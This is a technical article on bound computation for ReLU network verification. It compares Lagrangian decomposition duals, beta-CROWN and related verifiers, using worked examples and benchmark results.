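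In the two-neuron example, q(ρ) equals the earlier 2018 bound at μ = ρ, though the two methods differ in deeper networks. The example has only one hidden layer, and Dvijotham and colleagues left the last layer's activation in their objective, so their dual had no λ here. The same two steps therefore take ρ from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), where the bound stays at −0.4, and then to (−0.25, 0.5), where it reaches the relaxed optimum of −0.15. The disagreement between copies now drives the steps, with z2 = 1 against a2 = 0 in the first and z1 = 0 against a1 = 2 in the second.

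### Why the bound is at least as tight as the 2018 bound

Bunel and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network and any multipliers μ and λ of the 2018 dual, setting ρ = μ in the Lagrangian decomposition dual gives a bound at least as high as the 2018 dual's.

The proof compares the two duals on a single neuron. The decomposition minimises μ·z − g·h over the corners of the triangle, where h always equals max(0, z). The 2018 dual minimises two separate pieces, μ·z − λ·max(0, z) and (λ − g)·h. If h = max(0, z), the λ terms cancel and the pieces add up to the decomposition's objective. But the 2018 dual minimises over z and h independently, without requiring h = max(0, z), so its two minima can't add up to more than the decomposition's minimum.

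The 2020 paper restates the 2018 dual with a λ for every hidden layer, including the last, so the effect is visible in the small example.

| μ, also used as ρ | Decomposition | 2018 dual, λ = (0, 0) | 2018 dual, λ = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| (−0.25, 0.5) | −0.15 | −1.9 | −0.15 |

In the bottom row with λ = (0, 0), the minimum pairs z2 = −1 with h2 = 1, which no ReLU could produce, and this lowers the bound by 1. It also pairs z1 = 3 with h1 = 0, which lowers the bound by another 0.75. These two mismatches account for the whole difference between −0.15 and −1.9. The middle column also shows why two sets of multipliers are awkward to optimise. While λ stays at zero, the changes to μ that lead to the best bound make the current bound worse.

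The 2021 follow-up by De Palma and colleagues showed that the two bounds are always equal when λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ for each layer before the last and λₖ = −c for the last. This choice makes the coefficient of every h zero, so a mismatched h no longer affects the 2018 bound. The decomposition is therefore the 2018 dual restricted to these values of λ. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that Salman and colleagues had written down the same restriction in 2019, but without connecting it to Lagrangian decomposition or studying its effect on an iterative solver.

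The restriction doesn't change the best possible bound. The triangle relaxation is a linear program, so the best ρ and the best μ and λ both give exactly its optimum. The theorem is about the bounds before convergence, which a verifier uses when it stops early.

### The proximal solver

The supergradient method only gets corner solutions from the groups, and their copies of a variable may differ even at the best ρ. In the example, the relaxation's optimum has z2 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.75, partway along the upper edge of the triangle. At ρ = (−0.25, 0.5), the corners that attain the minimum for this neuron have z2 = −1 or z2 = 1. No choice of corners makes all the copies match, so the updates keep moving ρ away from the optimum and the solver relies on shrinking step sizes.

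Bunel and colleagues therefore built a second solver that keeps weighted averages of corners. It is a proximal method, which means that each step maximises q minus a penalty for moving far from the current ρ. For given copies, the best new multipliers are ρₖ + (zₖ − aₖ)/η, where η sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting this into the problem adds a quadratic charge for disagreement:

f + Σ ρₖ·(zₖ − aₖ) + Σ ‖zₖ − aₖ‖²/(2η)

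The quadratic terms tie the groups together, so comparing corners no longer solves the problem exactly. The solver approximates the minimum with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956:

1. Compute the prices ρₖ + (zₖ − aₖ)/η from the current copies.
2. Solve a group at these prices, using the same comparison of corners as before.
3. Move that group's variables a fraction γ of the way from their current values to the new corner.
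4. Go on to the next group, using the updated values at once. After two passes over the network, update ρ.

Along the line in step 3, the objective is a parabola, so a formula gives the best γ between 0 and 1. In the example, suppose ρ = (0, 0), η = 2, and the copies are a = (0, 0) and z = (0, 1). The multipliers are then (0, 0.5), and group 0's best corner has x1 = 1. With x2 = 0, this gives a = (2, 1). Moving a all the way there would remove the disagreement of 1 over z2 but create a disagreement of 2 over z1. The formula gives γ = 0.2, which moves a to (0.4, 0.2).

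The solver therefore needs no step-size schedule for the copies, and each Frank–Wolfe step has the optimal length for its direction. It still needs a value for η. A large η makes the inner problem easier but keeps the changes to ρ small. Each iteration also takes longer than a supergradient step. The solver can stop at any iteration and still get a valid bound by evaluating q at the current ρ.

Both solvers need a starting value for ρ. Bunel and colleagues showed that setting ρ to the values from Wong and Kolter's backward pass gives exactly Wong and Kolter's bound. De Palma and colleagues extended this to other methods that compute a bound in one backward pass, including CROWN, a 2018 method with a different rule for choosing the slopes α. They also showed that the 2018 dual can start from the same bounds. Such a start isn't always better than starting from zeros, as with Wong and Kolter's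 bound of −0.9 on the small example.

### Hundreds of subproblems on one graphics processor

Nearly all the computation in both solvers consists of calculating Wₖ₊₁hₖ + bₖ₊₁, as a network does in a forward pass, and Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, as backpropagation does in training. Bunel and colleagues could therefore build their solvers from the standard parts of PyTorch, a deep learning library. These parts also handle convolutions directly, without writing them out as the redundant matrix that a general LP solver needs.

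The same software runs a network on many images at once, which lets the solvers compute many bounds in parallel. All subproblems in the search share the same weights and differ only in their limits l and u and their multipliers, so the solver can stack these numbers into arrays and update the subproblems together. In the 2020 experiments, one graphics processor handled 300 subproblems at a time for the smallest network and 200 for the two larger ones. The solver started each subproblem from its parent's multipliers.

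Intermediate bounds can also be computed in parallel within a layer, because the upper and lower bounds of its neurons don't depend on one another. The layers still have to be processed in order, since each layer's bounds depend on the bounds of earlier layers. For each layer, Bunel and colleagues took the better of the bounds from interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's method, because their own solvers would have been too slow.

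### How close the bounds came to the LP optimum

Bunel and colleagues first tested the bounds without branching, on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images. The network had been trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 8 units on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For changes of up to 12 units, they computed upper bounds on the margin between the correct class's score and each of the other nine, and compared them with the exact LP optimum from Gurobi. A negative bound would show that the network was vulnerable. Computing these upper bounds is mathematically the same task as computing lower bounds.

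The 2020 paper compares the iterative methods at the same average running time. The supergradient method consistently produced tighter bounds than the 2018 dual, although it completed fewer iterations. Both used Adam with the same settings, so the difference comes from the choice of dual. The proximal solver did even better on average, but its results varied more from image to image.

They also applied the theorem directly, by optimising the 2018 dual and then using its μ as ρ. This tightened most of the bounds, so the inequality is usually strict in practice. Optimising ρ from the start was better in the vast majority of cases. On a normally trained network, the 2018 dual did even worse by comparison, and some of its bounds were still loose after 1,040 iterations.

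De Palma and colleagues repeated the experiment with all the iterative methods starting from CROWN's bounds, and the ranking stayed the same. A few iterations removed the loosest of CROWN's bounds. But the iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, so they are worthwhile only if tighter bounds save enough work elsewhere.

### The effect inside branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues also tested each bounding method inside BaBSR, using the same three CIFAR-10 networks on which Gurobi had been slow. Properties that timed out count as one hour in the averages.

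| Bounding method | Base: time, timeouts | Wide: time, timeouts | Deep: time, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| 2018 dual | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| Supergradient | 377 s, 5.8% | 920 s, 18.0% | 390 s, 7.2% |
| Proximal | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

BaBSR needed three to six times as many subproblems with the proximal solver as with Gurobi, because its bounds were slightly looser, but it was still much faster overall. Dividing the average times by the average numbers of subproblems gives about 0.08 seconds per subproblem on the base network and 0.23 on the deep one, compared with 1.2 and 10 seconds for Gurobi.

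Most of the improvement came from replacing Gurobi with a dual method that runs on a graphics processor. The 2018 dual cut the average time on the deep network from 3,007 to 509 seconds. The decomposition, with the proximal solver, then cut the time by another 24% on that network and by about 14% on each of the other two.

The comparison with Gurobi also depends on hardware. In these runs, Gurobi solved subproblems one at a time on a single processor core. De Palma and colleagues ran it on six cores, with several subproblems solved in parallel. They used 100 properties for each network, selected from the same dataset, so their times aren't directly comparable with those above.

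| Bounding method | Base: time, timeouts | Wide: time, timeouts | Deep: time, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, six cores | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| One backward pass | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| 2018 dual | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Supergradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

Gurobi was now 1.7 to 3.8 times slower than the proximal solver, down from 3.3 to 7.8 times slower in the 2020 runs. On the base network, the proximal solver barely beat the 2018 dual, and the supergradient method was fastest.

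The row for one backward pass gives results using the better of CROWN's bound and Wong and Kolter's for each subproblem. These bounds are so fast to compute that BaBSR got through an average of 725,628 subproblems per property on the base network, against 166,478 with the proximal solver. But they were too loose to prune enough of the search, and two thirds of the properties timed out. De Palma and colleagues attribute the timeouts partly to a one-pass method being unable to carry multipliers over from parent to child. The iterative methods can keep improving the same ρ as the search goes deeper.

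### What the 2021 follow-up changed

De Palma and colleagues built a verifier called BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) around the proximal solver. It kept the decomposition but changed the steps around it and the rule for choosing which neuron to split.

Once the final bound was fast to compute, the intermediate bounds took up a large share of the time. Splitting a neuron in an early layer can tighten the bounds on every neuron in the later layers, and BaBSR recomputed them all after each split, which can mean thousands of extra bounds per subproblem. BaDNB computes the intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, and uses CROWN instead of interval arithmetic to make them tighter. These bounds remain valid for every subproblem because each subproblem covers only part of the original problem.

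De Palma and colleagues measured these two changes separately, using the proximal solver and the new splitting rule throughout.

| Source of the intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 527 s | 246 s | 31 s |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 385 s | 248 s | 18 s |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, once at the start | 329 s | 230 s | 11 s |

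Computing the limits only once nearly tripled the number of subproblems on the wide network, from 15,750 to 43,953. The average time still fell because each subproblem took much less work.

BaDNB also adjusts the number of proximal iterations during the search. Early splits usually raise the bound more than extra iterations would, so the verifier starts with few iterations. Deeper splits tend to help less. BaDNB keeps a running average of how much each split has raised the bound, and it measures how much extra iterations would raise it on a test subproblem. When the gain from extra iterations, scaled down for the added time, exceeds the average gain from a split, BaDNB increases the number of iterations. Adjusting the number this way cut the average time from 230 to 166 seconds on the wide network and made a smaller difference on the others.

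Larger batches helped keep the GPU busy. In each round, BaDNB takes the 100 to 1,600 subproblems (depending on the experiment) with the lowest bounds and splits them together. It also uses the solver's intermediate results to look for counterexamples. BaBSR ran the network on the input from the LP's exact solution, but a multiplier method that stops early has no such solution, so BaDNB uses the last x from group 0.

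With all these changes, BaDNB averaged 309, 166 and 10.5 seconds on the three networks, compared with 809, 499 and 207 for BaBSR with the proximal solver. Much of the gain on the deep network came from the new splitting rule. On a larger network with 49,411 ReLUs, faster bounding alone helped little. Replacing Gurobi with the proximal solver in BaBSR reduced timeouts only from 35.7% to 33.9%, while BaDNB reduced them to 14.3%.

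The Oxford group's later verifier, OVAL, still offers the decomposition solvers as a bounding method, alongside the 2018 dual and beta-CROWN. Its documentation describes beta-CROWN as state of the art for the triangle relaxation.

### Replacing the boxes with zonotopes

The decomposition keeps each neuron's z between its own limits l and u, so the allowed values of a whole layer form a box, which ignores any relation between neurons. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) replaced the boxes with zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear function to a box. Their group, at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Washington, built directly on the Oxford team's decomposition.

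In the small example, z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = x1, so the reachable pairs (z1, z2) form a slanted parallelogram inside the box [−3, 3] × [−1, 1]. The minimum of 0.6 + max(0, z1) − max(0, z2) over this parallelogram is 0.1, at z1 = 0 and z2 = 0.5. The bound is therefore exactly 0.1 even with ρ = (0, 0), which proves the property without a split, while no choice of multipliers could do so with the boxes.

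The neurons in a group can no longer be handled separately. Jordan and colleagues proved that minimising over a zonotope in this way is as hard as verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard. They therefore divide each layer's neurons into small sets and solve the minimisation exactly over each set. For a pair of neurons, the solver only has to check the corners of a polygon, the points where its edges cross the axes, and the origin if the polygon contains it. Larger sets give tighter bounds but take longer.

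Their algorithm, ZonoDual, also relies on the fact that any ρ gives a valid bound. It first improves ρ using a version of the groups that is faster to compute, then evaluates the bound once with a tighter, slower version. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Jordan and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation's LP in less time.

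## How beta-CROWN puts dual variables into bound propagation

Beta-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang, Xu and four co-authors published in 2021, computes the same kind of bound as Lagrangian decomposition but developed from separate work. It is a form of bound propagation, which carries linear bounds backward from the output to the input, and it adds one multiplier for each split that branch and bound makes. None of its authors had worked on the Oxford and DeepMind duals. Zico Kolter had co-written the 2017 paper on a dual bound computed in a single backward pass. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana had built ReluVal and Neurify, two of the verifiers that Bunel and colleagues later described as branch and bound. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh had worked on bound propagation since 2018.

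### CROWN and its two lines per neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to find a radius within which no attack can change a classifier's prediction. CROWN bounds each activation between two straight lines. For an unstable ReLU with limits l and u, the upper line is the triangle's upper edge, and the lower line is α·z for some α between 0 and 1.

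The method starts from the output f, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs h. To get a lower bound, it replaces each h by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The result is linear in that layer's inputs z, which are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so the same step applies again. Repeating it back to the input gives a lower bound on f that is linear in x, and the minimum of this bound over a box has a closed form.

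In the two-neuron example, f = 0.6 + h1 − h2. The coefficient of h1 is positive and that of h2 is negative, so

f ≥ 0.6 + α·z1 − (z2 + 1)/2 = 0.1 + (2·α − 0.5)·x1 + α·x2.

Over the box this is at least 0.1 − |2·α − 0.5| − α, the same expression that Wong and Kolter's pass gave. The methods differ in how they choose α. Wong and Kolter used u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. Fast-Lin, an earlier method from some of CROWN's authors, made the same choice. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

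On large ReLU networks, this rule increased the certified radius by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin and took less than three times as long. CROWN also handles sigmoid, tanh and arctan, using tangents and chords as the two lines. A small area does not guarantee a good bound. In the example, z1 ranges over [−3, 3], so the rule picks α = 1 and gives a bound of −2.4, which is looser than the −0.4 from interval arithmetic and the −0.15 from the best slope.

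### From a fixed slope to a dual variable

Salman and colleagues, who included Zhang and Hsieh, connected these slopes to linear programming in 2019. As De Palma and colleagues explain it, a backward pass like CROWN's evaluates a Lagrangian dual at a single, usually suboptimal point. The slopes α correspond to dual variables of the triangle relaxation's LP, so the best slopes give the LP's optimum if the intermediate bounds stay fixed. The two lines of research had some contact before beta-CROWN, since the same paper also extended DeepMind's result about the optimum of its 2018 dual from ReLUs to other activations.

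In 2020, a team with some of the same members released auto_LiRPA, a library that derives the backward pass automatically for general architectures, including Transformers. The name is short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, another term for bound propagation. The whole computation is differentiable, so a program can compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every α.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this gradient to optimise the slopes inside branch and bound. Its bounding method, later known as α-CROWN, repeatedly computes the bound, moves each α in the direction that raises the bound, and clips it to [0, 1]. In the example, as α increases, the bound rises with slope 1 until α = 0.25 and then falls with slope 3, so the ascent settles at α = 0.25.

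Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the original problem and 10 for each subproblem, and processed 200 to 400 subproblems together on one GPU. Their verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR with an LP solver when the CROWN-style slopes were not optimised, and 4.5 to 44 times faster, depending on the benchmark, when they were.

### What goes wrong when a bound ignores the splits

α-CROWN uses only part of the information in a split. It makes the split neuron linear, but it still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the split.

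Xu and colleagues proved that this can make branch and bound incomplete. Their counterexample has one input x in [−1, 1], two identical neurons with z1 = z2 = x, and output f = h1 − h2. The output is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four leaves, which are subproblems with no unstable ReLUs. In the leaf with z1 < 0 and z2 ≥ 0, the method computes f = −x and returns a bound of −1, although no input satisfies both conditions. No neurons remain to split, so the verifier can make no further progress.

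To remedy this, the verifier occasionally used an LP solver. When the number of open subproblems reached 12,000, it solved them as LPs. If the LP proved a subproblem or showed that it was empty, the verifier tried the parent next, since success there would remove the whole branch.

Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that completeness returns if the LP solver detects every empty leaf. The two-neuron example shows that this condition is too weak. All four of its leaves contain inputs, so the check would remove none. In the leaf where both z1 and z2 are non-negative, f equals 0.6 + x1 + x2. Its minimum over the box is −1.4, at x1 = x2 = −1, but that point violates both splits, and the true minimum over the leaf is 0.1. The published proof assumes that bound propagation gives the exact minimum inside a non-empty leaf, but bound propagation gives the minimum over the whole input set. The verifier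 avoids this error because its fallback also computes LP bounds.

The order of splitting matters here. If the verifier splits z2 first, α = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.1 in one half and α = 0 gives 0.6 in the other, so α-CROWN finishes. If it splits z1 first, it has to split z2 as well and still can't finish. Splitting z1 fixes its slope at 0 or 1, so the verifier can no longer choose 0.5. Without the split constraint to compensate, a subproblem can have a worse bound than its parent.

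### Adding a multiplier for each split

Beta-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, adds the missing constraint to the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached hidden layer k with a lower bound of wₖ·hₖ plus a constant. The method then takes four steps.

1. **Relax the ReLUs.** Turn each coefficient w on h into a coefficient v on z. If the neuron always passes its input on, or a split makes it do so, v = w. If it outputs zero, v = 0. If it is unstable, v = α·w for w ≥ 0, and v = w·u/(u − l) for w < 0. In the last case, also add −w·u·l/(u − l) to the constant.
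2. **Add the β term.** For a split z ≥ 0, subtract β from v. For a split z < 0, add β to v. The multiplier β must be at least 0, and neurons without a split have none.
3. **Substitute the linear layer.** Since zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, the new coefficients are wₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀvₖ, and the constant increases by vₖ·bₖ.
4. **Repeat.** Continue to the input, then minimise the resulting linear function over the input set.

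The second step is valid because it never increases the expression inside the subproblem. If z ≥ 0, then −β·z is at most 0, and if z < 0, then β·z is at most 0. The expression therefore remains a lower bound on f for every input that satisfies the splits. Taking the final minimum over the whole input set can only lower the bound further. A large β also lowers the expression for inputs inside the subproblem, so the best value is usually not the largest.

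In the leaf with both inputs non-negative, the bound becomes

0.6 + x1 + x2 − β1·(2·x1 + x2) − β2·x1.

Its minimum over the box is 0.6 − |1 − 2·β1 − β2| − |1 − β1|. With both multipliers at zero, this is −1.4. Setting β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0 removes x1 and leaves 0.6 + 0.5·x2, whose minimum is 0.1.

| Leaf | f inside the leaf | Bound without β | Best β1, with β2 = 0 | Bound with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
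| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.6 + x1 + x2 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0 | 0.6 + 2·x1 + x2 | −2.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| z1 < 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.6 − x1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| z1 < 0, z2 < 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

All four bounds with β are exact and prove the property. Adding β to an existing CROWN implementation requires only one additional term after each ReLU layer. The method reduces to CROWN when all β are zero, and it has the same asymptotic complexity as CROWN when β is fixed.

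### The theorems

Unrolling the backward pass gives Theorem 3.1 of Wang and colleagues. Let C be the input set and Z the set of neuron inputs that satisfy the splits. Then

min f(x) over x in C and z in Z ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [(v + Pβ)·x + s·β + t].

The vectors v and s, the matrix P and the number t depend on the weights, biases, intermediate bounds and slopes. If C is a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the inner minimum is

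(v + Pβ)·x₀ − ε·‖v + Pβ‖₁ + s·β + t,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For fixed slopes, this is concave in β. A solver can therefore use gradient steps and reset any negative β to zero. As with the earlier duals, it can stop at any time.

In Theorem 3.2, Wang and colleagues derive the same formula as the objective of a dual LP. They write the triangle relaxation with the split constraints as an LP and take its dual, following Wong and Kolter's construction. The multipliers of the split constraints make up β. Dual variables also determine the slopes. If m₀ is the multiplier of h ≥ 0 and m₁ is the multiplier of h ≥ z, then α = m₁/(m₀ + m₁). In the example, α = 0.25 means m₀ = 0.75 and m₁ = 0.25.

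Corollary 3.2.1 follows from the equality of an LP and its dual. Write g(α, β) for the bound. If the intermediate bounds l and u stay fixed, then

max g(α, β) over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0 = the LP's optimum.

The corollary applies to the best possible multipliers, but gradient ascent may not find them because the problem is not concave when α and β vary together.

Theorem 3.3 states that branch and bound with beta-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Soundness follows from Theorem 3.1. Completeness depends on the leaves where every unstable neuron has been split. No slopes remain to choose there, so the bound is concave in β, and ascent with a suitable line search reaches the LP's optimum, which is exact in these leaves.

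Empty leaves need no separate LP check. Suppose that in Xu and colleagues' counterexample z2 were x − 0.5 instead of x. The leaf z1 < 0, z2 ≥ 0 would then require x to be both negative and at least 0.5. Giving both splits the same multiplier β adds β·x − β·(x − 0.5) = 0.5·β to the bound, which grows without limit as β increases. The verifier can discard such a leaf as soon as its bound is above 0. In practice, it rarely reaches a leaf where every unstable neuron has been split, because most runs finish or time out first.

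### How α and β correspond to ρ

The dual variables ρ in Lagrangian decomposition can be read directly from beta-CROWN's backward pass, even though the decomposition works with copies of variables and beta-CROWN works with linear bounds. Let vₖ be the coefficients on zₖ after the β step. If both methods use the same intermediate bounds, setting ρₖ = −vₖ in the decomposition gives exactly the same bound as beta-CROWN.

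In the example before any split, the optimal slope α = 0.25 gives z1 a coefficient of 0.25, so ρ1 = −0.25. The upper edge gives z2 a coefficient of −0.5, so ρ2 = 0.5. The decomposition's two steps reached the same values earlier, with a bound of −0.15. For an unstable neuron with w > 0, ρ = −α·w, which is −α when w = 1.

The same rule gives ρ for split neurons. After the split z < 0, v = β, so ρ = −β. After z ≥ 0, v = w − β, so ρ = β − w. In the leaf with both inputs non-negative, β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0 give ρ = (−0.5, 1). The earlier section on the 2018 dual used the same ρ to prove the half with z2 ≥ 0 before any split on z1, but there ρ1 = −0.5 came from a slope of 0.5 rather than from β1.

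Comparing the two methods on one neuron shows why their bounds agree. The decomposition minimises w·h − v·z over the neuron's triangle. For w ≥ 0 and v = α·w, the minimum is 0. For w < 0, the minimum is the constant that bound propagation adds for the upper edge. The expression is β·z for a neuron split at z ≥ 0 and −β·z for the other split, and in both cases it is smallest at z = 0. The decomposition handles a split by changing the limits of z, so it needs no separate β.

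De Palma and colleagues had already used this correspondence, in the case without splits, to initialise ρ from CROWN's bounds. Beta-CROWN keeps the multipliers tied to the backward pass while optimising them, so it searches a smaller set than the decomposition does. That set still contains an optimal point, but the optimisation problem is no longer concave.

### Recomputing the intermediate bounds

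The equality with the LP holds only while l and u are fixed. If bound propagation also tightens these limits during the optimisation, its bound can exceed the original LP's optimum, as Xu and colleagues argued for α-CROWN. The slopes in early layers affect the limits on later neurons, and tighter limits shrink the triangles there, so a gradient step can raise the final bound by improving the relaxation itself. A single LP can't do this, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem non-linear.

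Wang and colleagues include β in these calculations. The half of the example with z1 < 0 shows how much a split can tighten another neuron's limits:

- With the old limit of 1 on z2, the best bound is −0.15, at β1 = 0.25.
- A negative z1 means that 2·x1 + x2 < 0. Since x2 is at least −1, x1 must be below 0.5, so the upper limit on z2 falls from 1 to 0.5.
- The new upper edge is h2 ≤ (x1 + 1)/3. With β1 = 1/6, the x1 terms cancel and the bound is 0.6 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 0.1.

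This half is now proved without a split on z2. In the other half, z1 ≥ 0 raises the lower limit on z2 from −1 to −0.5, but the best bound reaches only about −0.07, so that half still needs the second split.

Bound propagation can compute the limit of 0.5 itself. In the half where z1 < 0, x1 is at most x1 − β′·(2·x1 + x2) for any β′ ≥ 0. Setting β′ = 0.5 leaves −0.5·x2, which is at most 0.5. The formula in Wang and colleagues' paper applies only the splits from earlier layers when it bounds a neuron, so it would miss this case, where both neurons are in the same layer. Adding the same-layer term is equally valid, though.

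Full joint optimisation takes a lot of computation because each hidden neuron has its own bounding problem, with its own α′ and β′ for all the layers before it. With L layers of d neurons, the number of variables grows as L²d². Wang and colleagues let all the neurons in a layer share these variables, which reduces the growth to L²d. Xu and colleagues had used a single set of slopes for all the intermediate and final bounds. This needs only about Ld variables but leaves less freedom to tighten the bounds.

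Even the reduced version was too slow to run for every subproblem. In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues optimised the intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only those of the neurons they split. De Palma and colleagues had made a similar choice for BaDNB.

The benefit of better intermediate bounds varied greatly between networks. On an MNIST network with changes of up to ε = 0.3, the LP with CROWN's intermediate bounds verified 3.5% of 200 images and took 22 seconds per image. Optimising the slopes jointly verified 14.0% in 2.7 seconds per image, without any branching. When Wang and colleagues gave the LP the intermediate bounds from joint optimisation, it also verified 14.0%. On six CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 2/255, joint optimisation gained at most one percentage point over the LP with CROWN's bounds.

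### Comparison with SDP-FO and PRIMA

A complete verifier can serve as an incomplete one if it stops early. The lowest bound among the open subproblems is valid for the whole input set, and it rises as the search continues. Wang and colleagues compared beta-CROWN, used in this way, with two methods that have tighter relaxations than the triangle relaxation. SDP-FO is a 2020 semidefinite programming verifier by Dvijotham, Bunel and others. PRIMA uses constraints that involve several ReLUs at once.

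The first comparison used one MNIST and six CIFAR-10 networks from the SDP-FO paper, with the same ε values as above. The networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives the percentage of images verified and, for the last two verifiers, the average seconds per image. "Search without β" is beta-CROWN's code with the β optimisation switched off, which approximates Xu and colleagues' verifier. The last column gives an upper limit, found by attacks, on the percentage of the tested images that any correct verifier could verify.

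| Network | CROWN | Search without β | SDP-FO | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 66.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 (136 s) | 70.5 (21 s) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 (344 s) | 46.5 (32 s) | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 (44 s) | 54.0 (12 s) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 (4.8 s) | 44.0 (5.8 s) | 50.0 |
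| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 (4.9 s) | 46.0 (5.6 s) | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 33.0 | 39.6 | 37.5 (34 s) | 41.5 (50 s) | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 (7.0 s) | 50.5 (5.9 s) | 57.5 |

SDP-FO needed more than 20 hours per image, so beta-CROWN was over a thousand times faster. SDP-FO's accuracies come from its own paper, and a figure such as 43.4% can't come from the 200 images used for the other methods, because accuracies on 200 images are multiples of 0.5%. Differences of one or two points from SDP-FO therefore mean little. A direct comparison on 100 random images supports the ranking. On each of two networks, beta-CROWN's bound after 3 minutes was tighter for every image than SDP-FO's after an average of 178 minutes.

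Much of the improvement on the MNIST network came from branching. Jointly optimising the slopes verified 14.0% without branching and 66.0% with it, and adding the split multipliers, β, raised this to 70.5%. Across the seven networks, β added between 0 and 8.5 percentage points and reduced the average time on six.

PRIMA was slightly faster on two of the CIFAR-10 networks and clearly faster on a third, but beta-CROWN verified more images on all seven. Both used one GPU, but PRIMA also used 20 CPU cores and beta-CROWN only one.

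A second comparison used nine networks and 1,000 images for each. Here MLP means a network with only fully connected layers, and 5 × 100 is the paper's label for its depth and width.

| Network | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP 5 × 100 | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST MLP 8 × 100 | 42.8% (301 s) | 62.0% (103 s) | 82.0% |
| MNIST MLP 5 × 200 | 69.0% (224 s) | 77.4% (86 s) | 90.1% |
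| MNIST MLP 8 × 200 | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) | 91.1% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7.0 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3.1 s) | 80.4% |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 44.6% (13 s) | 46.3% (6.8 s) | 48.1% |
| CIFAR ConvBig | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15.3 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR ResNet | 24.8% (1.7 s) | 24.8% (1.6 s) | 24.8% |

Some of the gains on the four small MLPs come from mixed-integer programming, which Wang and colleagues ran for 80% of the time budget to tighten some of the intermediate bounds. The convolutional networks are a cleaner test of beta-CROWN. On MNIST ConvSmall, its verified share was 0.5 percentage points below the upper limit set by attacks, compared with 13.4 for PRIMA. A looser relaxation can therefore beat a tighter one if it is fast enough to bound many subproblems.

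### Does Lagrangian decomposition need too many iterations?

Wang and colleagues criticise Lagrangian decomposition for being only as powerful as an LP and for typically needing hundreds of iterations to converge. They add that it can't easily optimise the intermediate bounds jointly. Xu and colleagues made the point about iterations a year earlier.

The first criticism is correct, but it applies to beta-CROWN too. By Corollary 3.2.1, the best bound beta-CROWN can reach with fixed intermediate bounds is the LP's optimum, as with the decomposition. Most of its subproblems used intermediate bounds that were fixed before the first split, except those of the split neurons. Joint optimisation can improve the initial bounds, but a decomposition solver could use the improved bounds too, so this is an advantage of the whole verifier more than of the β multipliers.

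The criticism about iterations is harder to judge because neither paper compares how many steps the two methods need to reach the same bound from the same start. Beta-CROWN used 20 steps of the Adam optimiser per subproblem, but the decomposition can start from CROWN's bound and stop before convergence, so it doesn't need hundreds of steps. Each step should take a similar amount of compute, since both methods mainly multiply by the layers' weights and their transposes.

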